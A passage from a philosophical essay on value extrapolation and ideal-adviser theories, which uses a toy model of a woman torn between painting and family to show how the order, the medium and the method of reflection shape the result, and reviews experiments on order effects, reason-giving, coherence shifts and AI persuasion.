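| Family, round 1 | 0.444 | Halves and Home tie |
| Painting, round 2 | 0.630 | Studio |
| Family, round 2 | 0.420 | Home |
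| Painting, round 3 | 0.613 | Studio |
| Family, round 3 | 0.409 | Home |

A full round turns *w* into (4*w* + 2)/9, which leaves it unchanged only at 0.4. Repeated rounds therefore bring *w* closer to 0.4, where Home beats Halves by 6.4 to 6. If she hears the case for family first, a round turns *w* into (4*w* + 3)/9, so *w* approaches 0.6, where Studio wins by the same margin. More rounds widen the gap in *w* between the two orders, from 0.11 after one round towards 0.2.

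The side that goes first is at a disadvantage here because the other side gets to answer. The stopping point matters for the same reason. If the AI stopped halfway through a round, just after the case for painting, it would pick Studio even in the order that otherwise leads to Home. An instruction to continue "until she has thought enough" doesn't specify which side should go last.

Long reflection also erases almost all the influence of Ines's starting weight. Each round leaves only 4/9 of it, so less than 2% remains after five rounds. If Ines started at 0.9, devoted to painting, she would end at about 0.41 and live in Home. If the AI simulated many versions of her with different starting weights, they would agree after long reflection only because the procedure had removed their differences, however impressive that agreement might look.

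This is a toy model. Nobody's concern for her family is a single number, real people get bored with repeated arguments, and the fraction of a third is arbitrary. The result also depends on the rule for changing *w*. Suppose instead that the case for painting doubles the odds, *w*/(1 − *w*), and the case for family halves them. The case for painting still raises *w* from 0.5 to 0.667, but the case for family then returns it to 0.5, so the order makes no difference. Updating on evidence by the rules of probability works like this, so a perfect reasoner who only learned facts would reach the same conclusion whatever order the facts came in.

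If the real Ines is swayed by whoever spoke last, giving the simulated Ines this tidier rule would mean that the AI was idealizing her instead of extrapolating her. The AI would then need some other reason to think the result was what she wants.

### Words and pictures

Richard Brandt's "cognitive psychotherapy", which tests a person's desires by vividly exposing the person to the facts, seems to avoid favouring anyone. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman 1988) describes the test as drawing on the accepted science of the day, publicly accessible evidence and the principles of logic.

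Velleman objects that the facts don't determine how to represent them. A person can take in the same fact as a sentence, a diagram, a picture or an imagined scene, and each may affect her desires differently. Requiring vividness rules out some of these, but a person can still represent a fact vividly in many ways.

Suppose the residency abroad would make Ines miss 400 of her daughter's bedtimes. She could read that number, look at a photograph of her daughter asleep, or imagine one particular evening when the girl asks where her mother is. Each represents the same absence, but the photograph would probably affect her more than the number. The case for painting is harder to illustrate, because a picture of a finished canvas shows very little of what ten years of serious work would be like for her.

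In the toy model, suppose the pictures make the case for family stronger, so that it moves *w* halfway to 0 instead of a third of the way. If she hears about painting first, the rounds now end with *w* near 0.25 and Home wins easily. If she hears about family first, they end with *w* near 0.5 and Halves wins, so painting can no longer win even when she hears about it last.

The obvious remedy is to make both cases equally vivid. Brandt advised people to imagine the outcomes as vividly and equally as they could, but accepted that they would fall short of ideal rationality. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* quotes his admission of "an inability to get everything adequately, or even equally, before the mind". An AI could make up for a person's limited attention, but it would still have to judge when a photograph of a sleeping child is exactly as vivid as the memory of a good day's painting. It has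 no common scale for this, just as it had none for her two columns of scores.

A good reason to use a vivid medium is that it can carry more information. The photograph may remind Ines how young her daughter still is. An AI could therefore check whether the vivid version gave her information that the plain version left out, and give less weight to changes that came only from intensity. This would catch crude manipulation, but it is less helpful when the medium conveys how something feels, because then the intensity is part of the information.

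### Living both lives

Living a life would convey more about it than any other medium. But David Sobel's objections to ideal advisers start from the claims that some lives can be evaluated only by someone who has lived them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. If Ines spent forty years in Studio first, she might experience every interrupted morning in Home as an intrusion, while if she lived in Home first, she might find the studio unbearably quiet.

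According to Muehlhauser and Williamson, Sobel thinks the most plausible way round this is an amnesia model. The adviser lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and so on. When she has lived them all, her memories return and she compares the lives.

The amnesia prevents one life from biasing her experience of the next, but the bias can return with her memories at the end. She then remembers every life from one particular outlook, and suddenly remembering a life from that outlook may be very different from living it. An Ines whose outlook was formed in Home might remember the long silences in the studio as loneliness, although at the time they were the best part of her day. Sobel also worried that the process would drive the adviser insane. A designer could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to Ines to speak for her would go mad, in which case there would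 be no suitable adviser.

Sobel still thinks there is a good reason to idealize. In a later paper, *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), he compares idealizing to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. These precautions give her a more accurate idea of what eating each flavour would be like.

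Ice cream flavours are easy to compare because tasting one doesn't change the taster much. Norlin (1995), reviewing Connie Rosati's work on ideal advisers, notes that a person who chooses licorice ends up with the same tastes she would have had if she had chosen peach. But someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of "resolute obtuseness" is choosing which of her sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. After forty years of either life, she can't undo its effects on her before trying the other.

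Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, questions whether a single viewpoint could take in all the points of view a person would have in her possible lives. In Norlin's summary, she worries that an adviser who could fully appreciate very different lives would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference among them. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that to compare the lives, the adviser would have to occupy conflicting points of view at the same time, even though experiencing something from one excludes experiencing it from another.

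Shemmer thinks this argument succeeds against Railton's theory as usually stated. Norlin replies that Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but doesn't show that she is impossible. He also suggests a less ambitious theory that he thinks Rosati might accept, in which full information means everything the person herself is capable of knowing.

Ines's case is easier than Norlin's because she already appreciates both painting and family life, so she does not have to become a chameleon to understand what is good about Studio and Home. But the adviser needs an outlook from which to weigh the two lives, and Studio, Home and her present life would each give her a different one. Norlin's limit on information would make the adviser possible, but it would not determine which outlook she should have.

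Ines might not favour the life she lived last. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, considers someone who knows that he will prefer being unmarried if he marries and prefer being married if he doesn't. If Ines were like him and lived Studio last, she would come out of it longing for Home. A designer therefore can't correct for order with a general rule that gives less weight to recent experience. He would have to know whether Ines tends to favour the life she has just lived or the other one.

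Some learning avoids these problems. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, begins with changes of mind that clearly look like progress. A thirsty man no longer wants to drink from a glass once he learns that it holds poison. A philosopher thinks less about becoming a lifeguard after hearing that lifeguards earn less than philosophers. In both cases, the person making the judgment stays much the same. Forty years of working as a lifeguard would teach the philosopher far more about the job than a salary figure could, but might also change what he wanted from a career.

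Loeb worries that it could take lifetimes to learn enough, and that the verdict may change as the person learns more. Brandt gave the procedure an end by limiting it to the science of the person's own day, but Loeb thinks this makes a person's good depend implausibly on when she lives. Studio could stop being good for Ines, for example, because someone published a new study of child development.

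An adviser with too much experience may also fail to see why a choice matters. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations that idealization removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Ines treasures this summer with her daughter partly because it will not come again. An adviser who had already raised the girl several times might not see why missing one summer matters, and would then underrate the family part's claim.

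### More self-control for whom

CEV also adds some self-control, which, according to Arbital, raises questions about "which parts of the self normatively get to control which other parts". Ines's two parts give opposite answers. Her family part thinks self-control means leaving the studio at five even when the work is going well, while her painting part thinks it means staying at the easel when she feels guilty about not going home. Each part thinks it should be in control and sees the other as the temptation.

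Suppose a designer sides with the family part, perhaps because duty sounds more like control than painting does. Ines learns to resist the appeal of painting, so the case for it moves *w* only a sixth of the way to 1, while the case for family still moves *w* a third of the way to 0. The rounds now end near 0.25 if she hears about painting first and near 0.375 if she hears about family first, so the result favours home in either order.

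The path dependence seems to have disappeared only because the designer made one side less persuasive, so that every route of reflection now leads to Home. An AI that tested for convergence, by checking whether different routes end in the same values, might wrongly report that Ines had no conflict. Convergence is good evidence about what she wants only if the procedure gave each side a chance to persuade her.

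Giving control to whichever part the person wants to have it works fairly well for Fred's hatred of Steve, but it may not work for Ines, because her second-order desires may conflict just as her original desires did. Her family part wishes she were less restless, and her painting part wishes she felt less guilty. A third-order desire could decide between these two wishes, but each part might have one of those as well.

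It is also unclear why second-order desires should win. In a footnote, Sobel cites Michael Smith's argument that theories in the tradition of David Hume, which base a person's reasons on her desires, offer no basis for following a second-order desire over a stronger ordinary one. In a reply to Rosati, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) suggests treating personal ideals as part of a person's motivational system. This seems accurate as psychology, but it makes Ines's ideal of being a calmer mother one more motivation for the AI to weigh, with no obvious authority over the others.

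Yudkowsky recognizes that extrapolating a person's wish to be better can make what he would want either more or less predictable. Someone who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer. But if someone is unsure what kind of person to become, as Ines is, hundreds or millions of their other decisions may depend on the answer.

She may still have some second-order desires that no part of her opposes. Both parts might want her to be less tired, and less afraid of what her own mother thinks of her. An AI could help her control her fear and exhaustion without favouring either painting or family, and it should probably do that first.

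### Averaging the routes

If no single order is neutral, the AI could try many orders and average the results. The average of 0.4 and 0.6 is 0.5, which gives Ines Halves. The long-run average is also 0.5 if the AI tosses a coin before each step to decide which case she hears.

Individual routes vary much more than the average suggests. With coin tosses, only about one long route in six ends with a weight at which Halves wins. Following the average would therefore give Ines a life that most of her reflected selves would not rank first. Halves may still be a fair compromise, but the AI should present it as a compromise between the routes, not as her conclusion.

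Averaging also assumes that there is something to measure. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel responds to David Enoch, who argues that checking a watch's batteries makes sense only because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a watch with a flat battery couldn't be wrong. Similarly, testers vary the order of ice creams because they assume the taster has a favourite that the order might hide. If Ines has an answer that doesn't depend on how she reflects, averaging may cancel out some errors. If reflection creates her answer, averaging is just one more procedure, and we need a reason why its result should count.

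Sobel replies to Enoch that idealization gives people a more accurate understanding of their options. This reply supports varying the order when Ines is learning what Studio would be like, because she can get that right or wrong. It gives less support to averaging how much she ends up caring about Studio.

Varying the order also doesn't remove the effect of the medium. If every route presents family in pictures and painting in words, the two orders end near 0.25 and 0.5. Their average is 0.375, so Home wins.

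Sobel mentions that testers can run a taste test double-blind, so that nobody, including its designer, is influenced by the answer they want. The designers of Ines's reflection should at least fix the order, the media and the length before they find out which life wins. If they kept trying new procedures until a result looked sensible, they could easily fool themselves. Arbital similarly warns that after a dozen tries at defining CEV, the attempt that finally passed would probably be the first "all of whose remaining flaws were hidden".

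### What every route supports

A more cautious AI would act only on conclusions that every route supports. If the routes are just the two orders, *w* ends between 0.4 and 0.6. Studio and Home each total between 4.6 and 6.4 over that range, Halves totals 6 and Drift totals 3. The AI could say that Drift is the worst of the four lives, but it couldn't choose among the others.

Adding more routes could leave fewer rankings that hold on all of them. If the routes include hearing about painting, or about family, almost without interruption, *w* can end anywhere from nearly 0 to nearly 1. When *w* is near 0, even Drift beats Studio. Only the ranking of Halves over Drift still holds on every route, as under the unanimity rule.

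A single bizarre route could block even a sensible conclusion. For example, Ines might join a cult and come out of it despising both painting and her family. The designer will want to exclude that route, but excluding routes is another way to favour one side. Yudkowsky excludes some himself. He says CEV should not extrapolate the person you would become by making your decisions alone "in a padded cell", and that it may leave out social influences not worth extrapolating, such as the most appealing trash-talk TV show.

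Shemmer offers a more principled way to do this. He proposes that advice from an idealized self should be justifiable, at least in principle, to someone the actual person has good reason to trust. In his example, a fully informed self goes through a religious conversion that the information permits but doesn't require. The convert thinks the actual person should follow, but from the actual person's point of view that would be unreasonable, even if she knows what the convert wants for her.

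An AI could apply this test to each change along a route. If Ines gave painting less weight because she learned that her son was being bullied, a friend she trusts could see why. But the friend could reasonably ask what was new if the change came from hearing the same speech about family for the third time.

This test helps a lot in the toy model. If the AI ignores repetitions, so that each case moves her only once, the two orders end at weights of 0.444 and 0.556. Halves ties with Home at 0.444 and with Studio at 0.556, so it comes at least joint first whichever case she hears first. This is probably the best of the repairs, because it removes one cause of path dependence instead of averaging over its effects. Brandt's procedure, which has people call the same facts to mind repeatedly, would fail the test.

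The test removes bad influences, but it doesn't determine how much the good ones should count. Ines's friend may see the justification for a change in either direction, because there are good reasons to care more about painting and good reasons to care more about family. The order still affects the weight, and the result depends on both cases being equally persuasive.

### Letting the procedure choose itself

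The designer could hand these choices to Ines. As Carlsmith pointed out, she may be as divided about how to reflect as she is about how to live. But people who disagree about an answer can sometimes agree on a method. In an example from Arbital, two scientists, Millikan and Nannikan, disagree about the mass of the electron, and each would hate to see the other's figure programmed into an AI. They might both accept an AI that worked out the mass from the evidence. According to Arbital, this is easier to accept before the AI has produced its answer.

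Ines's parts could agree on a method in the same way, provided neither could predict which side it would favour. In the toy model they can predict this, since each knows that it needs the last word. They might agree to toss a coin for the last word, but that would amount to a coin toss between Studio and Home, which each part values less than Halves. If Ines didn't reflect, her weight would stay at 0.5 and she would get Halves, so both parts would prefer to skip the debate.

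Couples sometimes make this kind of agreement by deciding not to have a certain argument again. It can be wise, and if Ines made it knowingly, an AI should respect it. The AI could infer from it what both parts of her can accept, but not what she would have learned.

Yudkowsky's solution is to let the procedure revise itself, so that the programmers don't have to get everything right at the start. Its rules change now if people would predictably object to them later.

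This could correct many errors. If the reflected Ines realized that she had seen photographs of one life and only descriptions of the other, she could ask to start again. But Yudkowsky also writes that one "cannot bootstrap from a vacuum". Finding a better procedure requires a satisfactory one to start from. He concedes that different starting definitions may lead to different self-consistent attractors, where applying the procedure to itself produces no further change.

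The toy model can have two such attractors. Suppose that whichever part has more weight chooses the order for the next round. If *w* starts at 0.49, the family part chooses to speak last, and *w* falls to 0.44 and eventually settles near 0.4. If *w* starts at 0.51, the painting part chooses to speak last, and *w* settles near 0.6. At either end point, the part with more weight is satisfied with the procedure. A difference of 0.02 at the start therefore determines whether Ines lives in Home or Studio, and asking her afterward whether she approves of how she reflected would not reveal the problem.

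Ines might do better if she also cared about fairness between her aims. From either end point, she could let the side that had been losing have the last word in the next round, and alternate after that. Each round would then end with weights between 0.44 and 0.56, and she would choose Halves every time. Self-revision would get her out of both attractors, but only because she applied a standard that belonged to neither side. A designer who built that standard into the procedure would be choosing Halves for her. If she doesn't hold it herself, the AI should show her both routes and where each one led.

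## What experiments show about reflection on divided preferences

Ines ends up in different lives depending on the order of the arguments because a made-up rule moves her weights that way. Real people may not reflect like that. Psychologists have partly tested whether they do by asking people the same hard questions several times or in different orders, and by changing how people think about a choice to see what they choose. Nobody in these experiments was deciding between two lives, and most participants spent only minutes on each question, so the results bear on Ines indirectly.

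### Does reflection converge?

A person with a settled view on a question should give the same answer each time it comes up. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking participants which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Participants read eight facts about each patient, including how many children the patient supported, how many years of life the transplant would add, and how much the patient used to drink.

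Each session contained 60 of these choices. Six of them appeared twice in every session, with the facts and the patients' positions shuffled so that people wouldn't recognize them. The design resembled that of an earlier study by Boerstler and colleagues, which had fewer than 50 participants. This study had 1,410, of whom 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks.

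For a typical repeated choice, between 6% and 20% of a person's answers differed from her usual one. People were most consistent when seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the facts split evenly, which is closer to Ines's situation. People who took more of the facts into account wavered more, and those who took longer to answer wavered slightly more. Slow answers may only be a sign of hard choices, so this doesn't show that thinking longer makes people waver, but it doesn't support the hope that thinking longer will resolve the conflict either.

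A rate of 20% is higher than it sounds, because someone who answered by tossing a coin would have a rate of only 50%. It is also a problem for the test suggested earlier, in which an AI acts on Ines's answer only if she gives the same one on five separate days. A person who gives her usual answer 80% of the time, independently each day, would still pass that test about a third of the time.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. A person's models tended to agree less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Participants whose answers to the repeated choices were fairly consistent tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on, and the most consistent of them gave increasing weight to the fact that mattered most to them. These participants seem to be converging on a simpler and firmer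 view.

The change could also come from fatigue. Someone comparing her two-hundredth pair of patients may look only at the number of children because that is quicker. Or she may have started without a clear view and formed one by choosing. Keswani and colleagues point out that an AI should probably ignore changes caused by fatigue and follow those that come from forming a view, but that a record of choices doesn't show which has happened. Suppose Ines answered sixty questions a night about how to spend her evenings, and by Friday was considering only her children's bedtimes. Her answers would fit a simple model, but they wouldn't show whether she had learned something about herself or was just tired.

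Other participants kept changing how much weight they gave each fact. An AI model trained on a person's own choices made errors about 16 percentage points more often for people who were inconsistent in both their answers and their weights than for people who were consistent in both. Learning from observed choices is therefore least reliable for people with internal conflicts, where understanding those conflicts is most important.

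People can answer a question again without reflecting on it, and laypeople may have had little practice with questions like these. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, studied people who reflect on moral questions for a living. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 academics from other fields.

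Participants judged versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless a man acts in a way that kills one. In Switch, he diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack where one person is standing. In Push, he shoves a hiker into its path, and in Drop, he pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. Each participant read Switch and one of the other two, in random order. Half of them also had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to think of arguments on both sides and other ways to describe the case.

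The order made a large difference to how people rated Switch. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), they gave it an average of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. The order also affected whether people thought the two cases were morally the same. Of those who read Switch first, 24% gave Push and Switch equal ratings, compared with 45% of those who read Push first.

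Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tested the effect of wording. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Participants read about the programmes in terms of either lives saved or deaths.

| Group | Chose the gamble when the text counted lives saved | Chose the gamble when the text counted deaths |
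|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% |
| Other academics | 43% | 83% |

Each philosopher in this comparison saw only one of the two wordings, assigned at random. The gap between the two groups can't be larger than the share of people whose answer depends on the wording. So, allowing for sampling error, at least 47% of these philosophers would have answered differently if they had seen the other wording.

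One could defend the philosophers by citing Mandel's argument that people naturally read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe programme better under that wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that people would then respond to the wording in the same way whether they saw it first or second. Instead, answers to the second scenario moved towards those given to the opposite wording, as if the first scenario had anchored them.

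Philosophers were not detectably less influenced by the order of the cases than other academics, even if they claimed expertise on these puzzles or said they already had a stable opinion. People told to reflect took about twice as long over the first trolley case (a median of 98 seconds instead of 49). Reflecting did affect their views, since 39% of them rated the two cases equally, compared with 54% of the rest. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that it brought the judgments of people who had read the cases in different orders closer together.

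If reflection is path-dependent, we would expect this pattern, in which more thought changes people's answers but the two routes don't converge. The direction of the effect is surprising, though. In the toy model of Ines's reflection, the side heard last has the advantage, but here the first case had more influence because people carried their judgment of Push over to Switch. A designer who gave less weight to whatever a person had heard last might have made this bias worse.

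Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of similar size in philosophers and other people. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later research has confirmed these effects.

In 2012, the order of the cases also seemed to influence which general principles philosophers accepted afterwards, but this more striking result did not replicate in 2015. One such principle was the doctrine of double effect, the view that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Support for it differed by 16 percentage points between the two orders in 2012 but by only 3 in 2015, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

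The evidence is mixed on whether principles are steadier than verdicts on cases. If they are, that is mildly encouraging for a scheme that works from a person's principles. But in the 2015 study, 32% of philosophers who had read Drop said that harming someone in person is better than harming them impersonally, compared with 22% of those who had read Push.

### Does the method pick the winner?

A method of reflection can also favour one option without changing the order of anything. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues asked some students to think about why they liked or disliked each of several posters before picking one to take home.

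According to Mind Hacks' *when giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013), two of the posters showed paintings, Monet's water lilies and Van Gogh's irises. The others were a cartoon of animals in a balloon and two photographs of cats with funny captions. The control group rated the same posters but instead explained why they had chosen their degree subjects. They gave the paintings about 7 out of 9 and the funny posters about 4, and 95% of them took home a painting.

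The students who thought about their reasons were more likely to choose a funny poster. Three weeks later, they were also less satisfied with their choice. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people who look for reasons concentrate on features that are easy to put into words and that sound like plausible reasons. It is much easier to say why a caption is funny than what is good about water lilies.

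Ines may have a similar problem. "My children need me" is a reason anyone can understand, but her reason for painting might be how an afternoon feels when the work is going well. An AI that helps her reflect by talking to her will keep asking for reasons, and each question may favor the aim she can explain more easily. This is more worrying because nearly everyone in the control group chose a painting. Most of the other students would have done the same if nobody had asked them why, so the method changed the choices of people who were hardly divided. A person with two aims of similar strength should be easier to move.

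The satisfaction result is not clear-cut, because the two groups took home different posters, and people may tire of a joke about a cat within three weeks however carefully they chose it. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, instead compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed their reasons agreed less with the experts than students who didn't. A second study, in which 243 students considered college courses, had a similar result. But this standard can't be applied to whether Ines should paint, because there are no experts on that question.

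These studies also don't show that she should stop giving reasons. Choosing a poster depends almost entirely on how much someone likes looking at it, while a decision about two years abroad involves schools, money and her mother's health, and she could easily overlook one of them if she went by feeling. As a precaution, the AI could ask which life she leans towards before asking her to explain, and then ask again afterwards. If her answer changes, the AI can check whether giving reasons brought up something she had forgotten or just something that was easy to say.

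Reflection usually ends in a decision, and reaching a decision seems to change how people see the arguments that led to it. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, gave college students a complicated legal case with conflicting arguments, including rival analogies. The students rated the arguments in isolation before they saw the case, and again after reaching a verdict. Their ratings shifted in favor of their verdict, so the case looked less evenly balanced than it had at first.

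Simon et al. (2004) also describe how, when the experimenters in this research varied the information behind a single inference, more students decided in favour of the side that the information supported. The students' views on the other inferences also moved towards that side, even on points that had little or nothing to do with the new information. Although the case was difficult and ambiguous, the students were very confident in their verdicts.

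Holyoak and Simon explain this with a network model. An argument strengthens the verdict it supports, and a verdict that is gaining strength makes the arguments for it seem better, until the network reaches a stable state.

An invented example shows how this could affect Ines. Suppose she rates four arguments about Studio and Home at 3, 2, −2 and −3, where positive numbers favour Studio. The ratings add up to zero, so she is torn. She then hears of a studio with slightly better light, which raises the second rating from 2 to 3 and the total to 1. If this slight lean moves every rating one point towards Studio, they become 4, 4, −1 and −2, and the total is 5. One point of new information has produced a five-point lean, and she will probably think the arguments favoured Studio all along. One point in favour of Home would have produced an equal lean towards Home.

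Later experiments suggest that the effect extends beyond that case. Simon et al. (2008) report similar shifts when people chose between attractive alternatives. Their ratings of the alternatives' features came to favour the one they chose. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, which also used a legal case, reports the same pattern of shifts when the researchers changed the strength of the evidence or the standard of proof. When participants changed their minds about the verdict, their view of the facts changed too.

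If deciding produces coherence, then coherence after a decision is poor evidence that the decision was right. This complicates Michael Smith's idea that a more coherent and unified set of desires is rationally preferable. An AI should therefore measure how well each life serves each part of Ines before asking her to choose.

However, the students had nothing at stake, and a shift that helps someone accept a decision may be welcome once she has made it. Ines has probably leaned one way or the other many times over the years and is still torn, and Emmons and King's students reported about as much conflict between their goals a year later. Leaning briefly toward one side evidently doesn't end every long-standing conflict, but it matters more if an AI detects it and acts on it.

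Some counsellors choose a method because it favours one side of a client's conflict. Motivational interviewing is a way of talking to people who are ambivalent about changing, such as a heavy drinker who half wants to stop. The counsellor draws out "change talk", the client's own arguments for changing. In a different procedure, decisional balance, the client goes through the pros and cons of both changing and staying the same. Miller and Rose (2015), in *Motivational Interviewing and Decisional Balance*, note that the original descriptions of motivational interviewing recommended that counsellors "explore ambivalence", which could describe either procedure. They distinguish the two and review the evidence to recommend when to use each.

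In both procedures, the arguments come from the client. A drinker who spends an hour explaining why he ought to stop hears only his own opinions, but the counsellor's questions determine which ones he rehearses. So an AI can't prove that it is neutral by pointing out that it only helped Ines express her own thoughts. If it spent a month asking her what she would gain by painting more, it would be promoting Studio, even though she supplied the arguments.

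Miller and Rose (2009), in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*, cite a large base of clinical trials behind motivational interviewing and try to identify how it works. Its one-sidedness is easy to defend when the client is drinking himself to death. Nobody has a comparable reason to take a side between Ines's painting and her family, so an even weighing suits her better. An even weighing isn't neutral for everyone, though. A drinker who has nearly decided to stop could lose some of his resolve if a counsellor asked him to list everything he enjoys about drinking.

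### When an AI guides the reflection

Many people already let software influence what they think about, and that software needs some measure of what they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared engagement, or what users react to, with what users say they want to see.

Twitter's engagement-based ranking amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to people on the other political side, compared with a feed that showed the newest posts first. Users said these posts made them feel worse about that side, and they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm selected for them. Milli and colleagues also considered a feed ranked by users' stated preferences, which contained less anger and hostility but might have reinforced users' existing views by showing them more posts they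 agreed with.

A user who reacts to a furious post and then says she would rather not have seen it is a little like a divided person, and the feed will reflect a different side of her depending on whether it is based on her reactions or her stated preferences. The stated preference seems to deserve more authority, as it does for Frankfurt's unwilling addict. But it has its own bias, and a rating given just after reading a post involves very little reflection. For Ines, the lesson is mainly to distrust both signals, since she might linger over photographs of other people's studios at midnight and say at breakfast that she only wants to see recipes.

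A chatbot can argue with a person, while a feed only chooses what she sees. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether their partner was human. The table gives the average change in agreement, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

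| Persuader | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 to 14 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the issues, researched them for about eight hours on average, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the human persuaders had an estimated effect above the AI systems' average. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI raised donations by 21 pence over the control group, while professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

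The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from quantity. It wrote 294 words per message against the debaters' 54, and replied almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to about human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted the average change in agreement very well (*R*² = 0.89).

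Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false (*r* = 0.05). Ines would notice if an AI got her daughter's bedtime wrong, but she couldn't so easily check a claim about how most people feel ten years after giving up a career.

An AI that guided Ines's reflection might influence her much less than these systems influenced their partners, because it would not be trying to win. It could still favour one side by accident. If it knew thirty facts about child development and five about a serious painter's life, an honest summary of everything it knew would favour Home much more strongly. The experiments suggest some simple precautions, such as short messages, time to reply, and roughly equal numbers of claims for each aim. Equal numbers would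 not guarantee that both sides were equally persuasive, but the AI could at least count the claims. It should also check them itself, because the person it is talking to probably won't catch the false ones.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 people from the first three experiments rate the proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the fourth experiment, a new donation decision after about four and a half months also showed no detectable effect. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up, though the drop is large.

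The decay gives Ines a reason to wait. Suppose a conversation moved her weight on painting by the same number of points, although agreement with a policy is not the same measure as a weight on an aim. Her weight would rise from 0.50 to about 0.63, and Studio would have the highest total. Ten months later it would be back to about 0.52, and Halves would be ahead again. If the AI had booked the residency on the evening of the conversation, she would already be abroad when the effect wore off.

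Waiting for the effect to fade works only if the conversations stop. If Ines consults an assistant every day, the effect never has ten months to fade. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound it.

### From two minutes to a lifetime

Value extrapolation could remove the inconsistency in these participants' answers without determining which answer to keep. A supporter could attribute the inconsistency to haste, fatigue or carelessness, which extrapolation is meant to correct, and would be partly right. A philosopher who noticed that saving 200 people out of 800 means letting 600 die would presumably give the same answer under both wordings. But she could be consistent either by always taking the gamble or by never taking it.

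The experiments are most informative about where extrapolation starts. An AI that modelled people accurately would begin with simulated people who anchor on the first case, prefer reasons that are easy to say, and reinterpret the evidence once they lean towards a verdict. A designer who expects different routes of reflection to converge should therefore be able to say what in the procedure removes these tendencies. "More time" isn't a sufficient answer, since doubling the time people spent on trolley cases didn't reduce the effect of the order in which they saw them. But the extra time was less than a minute, so this result doesn't show what fifty years of reflection would do.

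Short studies also can't show how small effects combine over time. They might cancel out, as random lapses of attention tend to do, or each might make the next more likely, as with Ines's four arguments. Persuasion faded in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, which favours the first possibility for people living ordinary lives. During those months they read other things, talked to other people and forgot most of what the AI had written. A simulated Ines would have such corrections only if someone put them into the simulation. A designer who left them out, perhaps to let her concentrate, might be removing what keeps real people from adopting the views of whoever last persuaded them.

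Participants in these experiments also faced choices unlike hers, between strangers' lives, between posters, or between policies they may not have thought about before. A woman who has wanted to paint since she was twelve has a firmer starting point, which could make her harder to sway, but her nearly balanced aims could make her easier to sway. We can't tell from these studies which would matter more.

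No experiment has tested people with abilities beyond the human range, such as perfect memory or the power to edit their own desires. Philosophers are perhaps the closest approximation to an extrapolated person, since they have more training in argument than most people and more practice with the cases, and they did no better than other academics. That counts against the idea that a modest amount of extra skill brings agreement. A much larger amount might still do so, but no experiment supports that prediction. In Yudkowsky's terms, the experiments cover only volitions at a short distance from the actual person.

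Researchers could recruit people who are torn about a real decision, such as whether to move abroad or have another child, and have an AI take each of them through both sides in random order over a month. They would record how much each side mattered to the participants before the AI asked for any verdict, and again a year later. A year is a small part of a life, but long enough to show whether participants who started from different sides had moved closer together, and whether they were still torn.
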